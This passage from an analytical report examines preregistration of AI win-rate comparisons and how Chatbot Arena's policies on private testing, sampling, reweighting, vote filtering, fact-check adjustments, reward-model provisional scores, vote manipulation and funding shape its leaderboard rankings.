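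Software can enforce some of the other fields. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) uses automatic checks that reject any edit to the registered file, even of one character. Its program also stops if the provider returns a different model version from the one in the plan. If the researchers find a real flaw after the experiments, they leave the original file unchanged.

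### Would developers do it?

A developer with a clearly better model gives up little by preregistering, but in a close contest, where readers most need the protection, it gives up its best chance of announcing a win. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 published AI evaluation results. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported a result, the outsiders filled in 16.6% of the basic fields needed to reproduce it, and the developers filled in 0.0%. Developers who don't publish their settings with their results are unlikely to volunteer them in advance.

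Registration in medicine took more than goodwill, and preregistration of win-rate comparisons probably needs a similar push. Thomas and colleagues suggest that conferences encourage preregistration for any study that uses a model as a judge. A large customer could also ask for it before signing a contract, and would have a stronger motive than a conference because a misleading win rate could cost it money.

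Even a willing developer can write a plan so vague that it rules out almost nothing, such as "We will compare the models on challenging prompts using a strong judge." Attaching the code and the judge's full instructions leaves much less room for later choices, as Han and Kim's study shows. A dishonest developer could also file ten plans privately and reveal only the one that worked, a weakness that van Miltenburg and colleagues acknowledged. This is harder on AsPredicted, which blocks near-identical submissions, and on the Open Science Framework, which eventually makes every plan public, but it is still possible with plans that differ enough.

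Søgaard and colleagues worry more broadly that registration could push researchers towards safe, predictable questions. They point to influential work that began with curiosity about how a model behaved, and they would require registration only where a false result could do serious harm, such as in medical or legal applications. They also argue that mistakes in language research do little harm because others can quickly repeat the work.

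That last argument is weak for win rates on private prompts, which outsiders can't repeat. The case for exploration is stronger, but it doesn't conflict with preregistering a launch claim. A team trying to find out why its model loses on poetry should look at the data in every way it can think of. It needs a preregistered plan only before publicly claiming that model A beats model B.

Registration also leaves the developer free to choose which claim to make. After enough private testing, it can register a comparison it already knows it will win, either against a weak opponent or on a narrow type of request. The win rate would be genuine, but readers would not know how many other tasks the developer had considered and avoided unless the developer honestly filled in the field for earlier results.

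Hofman and colleagues also note that researchers can preregister a measure that poorly reflects success in real use. GPT-6 Luna was one of Han and Kim's registered judges, and its ranking barely agreed with the voters'. If they had registered it as their only judge and followed the plan exactly, their ranking would have been close to random by the voters' standard.

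## How far do crowd arenas take the choices away from developers?

A developer that tests its model in-house can choose the prompts, the opponent, the judge and the scoring rule. In a crowd arena, it loses most of those choices to the site's visitors and the company that runs the site.

### What the design removes

The table goes through the main features of Chatbot Arena as Chiang and colleagues described it in 2024.

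| Feature | Choice the developer loses | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors write the prompts | Picking requests that suit its model | Train on similar requests |
| Software draws the opponents | Picking a weak baseline | Choose when to enter |
| Any visitor can vote | Picking a friendly judge | Learn what the visitors like |
| The site hides names until after the vote | Relying on its brand | Give its model a recognisable style |
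| One published method scores all the votes | Picking a tie rule or a length adjustment | Quote the category where it ranks highest |

An arena can pair models at random without giving every pair an equal chance. Chiang and colleagues proposed drawing a pair more often when another vote on it would reduce the uncertainty most. In their simulations, this rule needed 4,400 votes to estimate the win rates between models as precisely as uniform pairing did with 6,800. Developers have no say in the pairing under either rule.

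Developers also keep some control over how their models run. Under Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (last updated April 30, 2026), a developer may choose its model's system prompt. Someone also has to choose the reasoning effort. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 joined the text leaderboard twice, at "high" and "max" effort, and an announcement can quote whichever entry ranks higher.

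### The current policy on private testing

A developer can't hide a poor result for a model that is already public. Once Arena starts testing such a model, it collects at least 1,000 votes and publishes the score, and it won't pause or stop testing on request.

The rules for unreleased models are looser. Arena gives each one an anonymous label, sends the result privately to the developer and then takes the model off the site. The developer can withdraw a model before its test is complete, and can test as many variants as the site has room for. By April 2025, Arena had run more than 300 pre-release tests and evaluated more than 400 public models. Every battle has to include at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles have to be between two public models, so up to 80% can include an unreleased one.

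When a privately tested model is released, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version. This rule is broader than Arena's 2025 proposal because it applies however many variants the developer tested. It is also vaguer, because it requires "enough" fresh votes where the proposal specified 2,000.

Arena asks for written confirmation that the tested and released models are identical only when a developer wants a leaderboard score before general release. That developer must also promise publicly to release the model within two weeks of the score and keep it available to Arena for at least 30 days. If the released model differs from the tested one, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until Arena can test it again. A developer that tests privately and then releases a model in the ordinary way doesn't have to sign anything, although the model's preliminary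 score may be based on votes cast before the release.

These rules would probably have kept the experimental Llama 4 Maverick off the leaderboard, since Meta didn't offer that version to the public. They do much less about choosing the best of many variants. The table compares the policy with the five reforms that Singh and colleagues asked for. (Anyone can download an open-weight model. A fully open-source one also comes with the materials needed to rebuild it.)

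| Reform | Policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every tested variant, with no withdrawals | Not adopted |
| Limit the number of private variants per developer | No limit except the site's capacity |
| Retire proprietary, open-weight and open-source models at equal rates | Not adopted |
| Sample models fairly, using the rule that Chiang and colleagues proposed | Partly. Public models usually have equal chances, but new and leading ones can get more |
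| Disclose which models have been removed | Adopted, with a public list |

The first two reforms would do the most to expose selection among private variants, and Arena has adopted neither. Readers still can't tell whether a new model in first place was the developer's only candidate or the best of thirty.

### Who gets the battles

The reforms on sampling and removal concern choices that Arena itself makes. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google's models received 19.2% of all the arena's data and OpenAI's received 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%, an average of about 0.36% each.

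Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever built them, because visitors prefer good models. Large developers often have several good models. Arena also disputed a figure of 8.8% for the share of open-source models and gave its own figure of 40.9% for open models. Most of that disagreement is about definitions, because Arena's figure includes open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma, which the 8.8% figure excludes.

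Both sides agree that some developers get many more battles than others. More battles make the ratings of a developer's models more precise. By the formula used earlier for evenly matched opponents, the standard error is about 5.5 points with 4,000 votes and 17 points with 400. Developers with more battles also see more of the prompts that visitors type, which they can use for training.

Arena says its ratings stay unbiased however it sets the sampling probabilities, because it reweights the battles. Since July 2025, it has weighted each battle in inverse proportion to how often battles like it appear. Suppose model A wins 60% of its battles against B and 40% against C, and B and C have the same rating. If A meets B 900 times and C 100 times, it wins 58% of its battles and looks about 56 points stronger than either. If the two opponents are weighted equally, A's weighted win rate is 50% and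 its rating is the same as theirs.

The correction raises A's standard error from 1.5 percentage points to 2.6, because the 100 battles against C now count for half the result. Arena acknowledged that its intervals became wider and that more models would share a rank.

Reweighting can't make up for missing votes, which is a problem when Arena retires a model. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had effectively stopped appearing in battles, although Arena had listed only 47 as retired. Arena now lists all of them. It may retire a model because the public can no longer use it, its developer has a newer version, or several developers offer cheaper models with better scores.

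Those are sensible reasons, and an arena that kept every old model would waste its visitors' time. But a retired model's rating comes from the prompts people sent while it was active. Suppose a model wins 40% of its battles on coding prompts and 60% on everything else, against average opponents. If a fifth of the prompts are about coding, it wins 56% overall and its rating is 42 points above average. If coding prompts later grow to half, the rating of a model that is still active falls to average, while an identical retired model keeps its 42 points.

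### Rules that change after the votes are in

Arena, not the developer, decides how to count votes and can change the method. It has recorded such changes in its public changelog since July 2025, which is more than most evaluators do.

Many entries concern which votes to discard. In July 2025 Arena improved its method of limiting repeats of the most common prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. It also strengthened its filter for conversations where the visitor tried to find out a model's identity, which affected fewer than 4%. In October 2025 it narrowed its definition of a coding prompt and applied the new definition to old votes. Arena could reasonably have set each filter's threshold differently. When it applied its filters more consistently in January 2026, it reported that the rankings barely changed, so the exact settings may not matter much.

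Other changes affect a single model. On July 12, 2026, Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards, including those for code and search, using only votes from July 1 onwards. Arena didn't give a reason in the changelog entry, though it may have had a good one, such as a change to the model.

In May 2026, Arena decided to count battles from direct chats, which changed the mix of votes as well as the number. The new battles tend to have longer and harder prompts, with more coding. They also contain no ties, because Arena uses only the ones where the visitor picks a winner. Arena could already see about two months of these votes when it made the decision, although nothing suggests that it wanted to help a particular model.

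Leaving out ties widens the gaps between models, and the leaderboard now mixes votes from battles without ties with votes that include them. The battles without ties also favor models from the company whose model wrote the earlier turns, and Arena corrects for this advantage. But Arena has some influence over which company that is, because in May 2026 it made Max, its own software that chooses a model for each prompt, the default in direct chat.

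### Votes plus fact-checking

In July 2026 Arena added a ranking that combines human votes with the accuracy of the answers. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take a random sample of battles and split each answer into separate factual claims.
2. Keep the claims that can be checked on the web, and have AI search agents estimate the probability that each is true.
3. Average the probabilities for each answer and compare the two averages.
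4. Fit one set of ratings to the human votes and the accuracy results together.

The third step produces a score between 0 and 1 for answer A:

accuracy result = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(q_A − q_B) ÷ T))

q is the average probability for each answer, and T controls how much a difference in q counts. Arena sets T so that the accuracy results vary as much as the human votes do. If q is 0.95 for A and 0.85 for B, and T is 0.1, A gets 0.73 of a win.

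If only one answer makes checkable claims, that answer ties when the claims are mostly true and loses when they are mostly false. A model that avoids claims can't lose on accuracy, but Arena expects voters to mark it down for being unhelpful.

In the last step, Arena gives accuracy a weight of 25%. That number can decide which of two close models comes first. Suppose A wins 52% of the human votes against B but only 40% on accuracy. With a weight of 25%, its combined score is

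0.75 × 52% + 0.25 × 40% = 49%

so B leads. With any weight below about 17%, A leads.

The weight on accuracy also matters commercially. Arena found that as it increased, OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models rose or stayed level, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fell or stayed level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 fell sharply. Arena has avoided most of the argument over the weight by leaving the adjustment off by default. Visitors have to select it under "Corrections" in the leaderboard's filters, according to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards*. Changing the default would move some companies up and others down without any new votes.

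The adjustment addresses a weakness of human votes, since few visitors check an answer before choosing it. Arena had its agents check more than 1.3 million claims from about 130,000 text battles, and they rated 87% of the claims as true. But the agents are a judge setup too, and their verdicts depend on what Arena counts as a claim and which websites the agents treat as reliable.

### Scores before anyone has voted

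Arena used to take days to rate a new model. Since July 30, 2026, it has published a provisional score, labeled "AutoEval", as soon as a model is released. The score comes from a reward model, a language model that Arena trained on millions of its visitors' votes to predict which answer a visitor would prefer. The new model answers prompts from real battles, and the reward model compares its answers with those of other models. Arena fits these results together with human votes on the older models, and updates the score when enough people have voted.

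To test the method, Arena trained a reward model on votes up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score models released later. Its scores had a rank correlation above 0.98 with the scores from human votes. In head-to-head comparisons among more than 40 models, the reward model identified the better one over 90% of the time when the gap was more than 10 points, and every time when the gap was more than 15.

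That is an impressive result, and it used models that were new to the reward model. It is weaker evidence about the contests that attract the most attention, because first and second place are often less than 10 points apart. The correlation across 40 models can also be high despite a large error on one of them, such as a model with an unusual style.

With AutoEval, a chat model's first published rating, the one most people see on launch day, now comes from a reward model that Arena built, trained and can retrain. Arena also suggests using AutoEval to pick the most promising models from a large pool before a full test with human voters. If developers can do that, the site's capacity will no longer limit how many variants they can compare. They could screen hundreds and send only the best few to human voters. A variant might do well by exploiting a quirk of the reward model, though fresh votes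 would later correct that part of its score.

### What outsiders can check

LMArena made the leaderboard code open source in December 2025, so outsiders can run it themselves. In April 2026, Arena also released the full history of its leaderboards, covering almost three years and hundreds of models. With it, outsiders can see when a model's score changed and compare the date with the changelog.

Arena releases only "a fraction" of the voting data it collects, though it writes that anyone can audit the leaderboard with what it releases. Outsiders can rerun the code on that sample, but they cannot recompute today's ranking, check which votes the filters removed or count each developer's private tests.

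Arena could close much of this gap without publishing any conversations. For each battle, it would need to release only the two models, the verdict, the date, the prompt category and whether a filter removed the vote. It could replace the names of unreleased models with permanent codes and still name their developers.

### Who votes

Chiang and colleagues expected most of Arena's early visitors to be hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try out language models. The audience had grown to more than 10 million people a month by June 2026, but it still consists of people who choose to visit. Arena had recorded about 700 million conversations and 82 million votes by then. Most conversations therefore end without a vote, and people who vote may differ from those who don't.

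Crowd voters seem to be reasonably careful. In 2024, Chiang and colleagues had experts judge 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo and either Llama 2 13B or GPT-3.5 Turbo, checking facts with a search engine when necessary. The experts agreed with the crowd voters 73% to 83% of the time and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo was clearly stronger than both opponents, so agreement is probably lower for today's leading models, whose answers are harder to tell apart.

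An open site must also deal with dishonest voters. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, worked with Arena's developers to measure the risk on an offline copy of the site. They found that roughly a thousand votes could change the ranking if the site had no defences. Hiding the models' names gave limited protection, because software could identify the model behind an answer more than 95% of the time.

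Each model's rating depends mainly on its own battles, so a thousand votes can matter even though they are a tiny share of 82 million. Suppose a new model has won 2,000 of 4,000 battles. Adding 200 false wins would raise its win rate to 52.4% and its rating by about 17 points, enough to pass several models on a crowded leaderboard.

Arena already had some defences, including bot detection and limits on how often one visitor can vote, and Huang and colleagues proposed others, such as requiring voters to log in. They concluded that these measures make manipulation much more expensive. Since September 2025, Arena has also discarded votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. A strict filter will also discard votes from honest people with uncommon tastes. Arena doesn't publish the threshold, because cheats would use it, so outsiders can't tell how many honest votes the filter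 removes.

### Who pays

Arena began as a student project at Berkeley and became a company in 2025. That September it launched AI Evaluations, a paid service for businesses and for the developers whose models Arena ranks. In June 2026 its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, announced in *$100M in eight months* that annualised revenue had passed $100 million. According to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026), the money comes from AI Evaluations, and customers pay for what they use instead of subscribing. A developer unhappy with Arena can therefore cut its spending quickly.

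Arena was valued at $1.7 billion in January 2026, according to Cooley's *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026). In October it raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, in a round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026). Both firms have also backed companies near the top of the leaderboard. Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI, and Lightspeed led a large investment in Anthropic in 2025.

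Credit-rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest, because the companies that issue bonds pay for the ratings. There is no public evidence that Arena has changed a score to please a customer. Doing so would be risky, because a rating that didn't fit the released votes would attract attention, and Arena's business depends on trust in the leaderboard.

Favouritism would be harder to detect in decisions that have no single right answer, such as when to retire a model or which adjustment to make the default. The clearest case is private testing, which Arena's policy limits only by the site's capacity. Arena doesn't explain in the policy how it divides that capacity between paying customers and everyone else. It could address much of this concern by publishing the names of the ranked companies that pay it and the number of private tests each has run.

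Arena also helps improve some of the models it ranks. In October 2026 it reported that training on 5 million of its votes had raised FLUX.2-dev, an image generator, to second place on Arena's text-to-image leaderboard. The result shows that the votes are valuable training data. It also means Arena had a stake in one of the entries on its own leaderboard.

### Arenas with other voters and other owners

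Other organisations have tried to fix particular weaknesses of this design. HUMAINE, a study by Petrova and colleagues for Prolific, replaced self-selected visitors with paid participants from 22 demographic groups and weighted the results to match the British and US censuses.

Suppose people under 35 prefer model A to model B 60% of the time, and older people prefer it 45% of the time. If 70% of an arena's voters are under 35, A wins 55.5% of the votes. If only 35% of the adult population is under 35, the weighted result is

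0.35 × 60% + 0.65 × 45% = 50.3%

and A's lead almost vanishes. Weighting works only for traits that the organisers record. A panel that matches the census on age and ethnicity may still contain too many people who are comfortable with computers, since everyone on it signed up to do paid tasks online.

Petrova and colleagues also asked participants to compare the models on several qualities. About 65% of the comparisons on trust, ethics and safety ended in ties, compared with 10% when participants chose an overall winner. Ordinary conversations may give people little reason to prefer one model's ethics to another's. Recruiting people costs money, so a panel like this can't collect as many votes as a free website. Prolific also sells its participants' work to AI developers.

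Scale AI, which supplies training data, launched SEAL Showdown in September 2025. Its voters already do paid work for Scale and use its chat tool, where comparing two answers is optional. Scale has background information about them, so it can publish separate rankings by country, language, profession and age. These rankings help readers who want to know what Spanish-speaking lawyers prefer, for example, but they also give developers many more first places to advertise. Scale has a greater conflict of interest than Arena, because it sells data to companies on its leaderboard and one of them, Meta, bought 49% of it in 2025.

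A publicly run arena does not rely on income from the companies it ranks. France's Ministry of Culture launched compar:IA in October 2024, partly to collect more French-language data. Visitors compare two anonymous models, as on Arena, and after voting they see the models' names and an estimate of the energy each used. The ministry publishes the conversations and votes for anyone to use.

Its first ranking, in November 2025, put Mistral Medium 3.1 first, ahead of Google and OpenAI models that placed above it in other rankings. Mistral is a French company, so some commentators suspected national favouritism. French-speaking voters may also have preferred the model because it writes French well or because they liked how it presents its answers. Because the votes are public, sceptics can refit the ratings, adjust for style and see whether Mistral keeps its lead.
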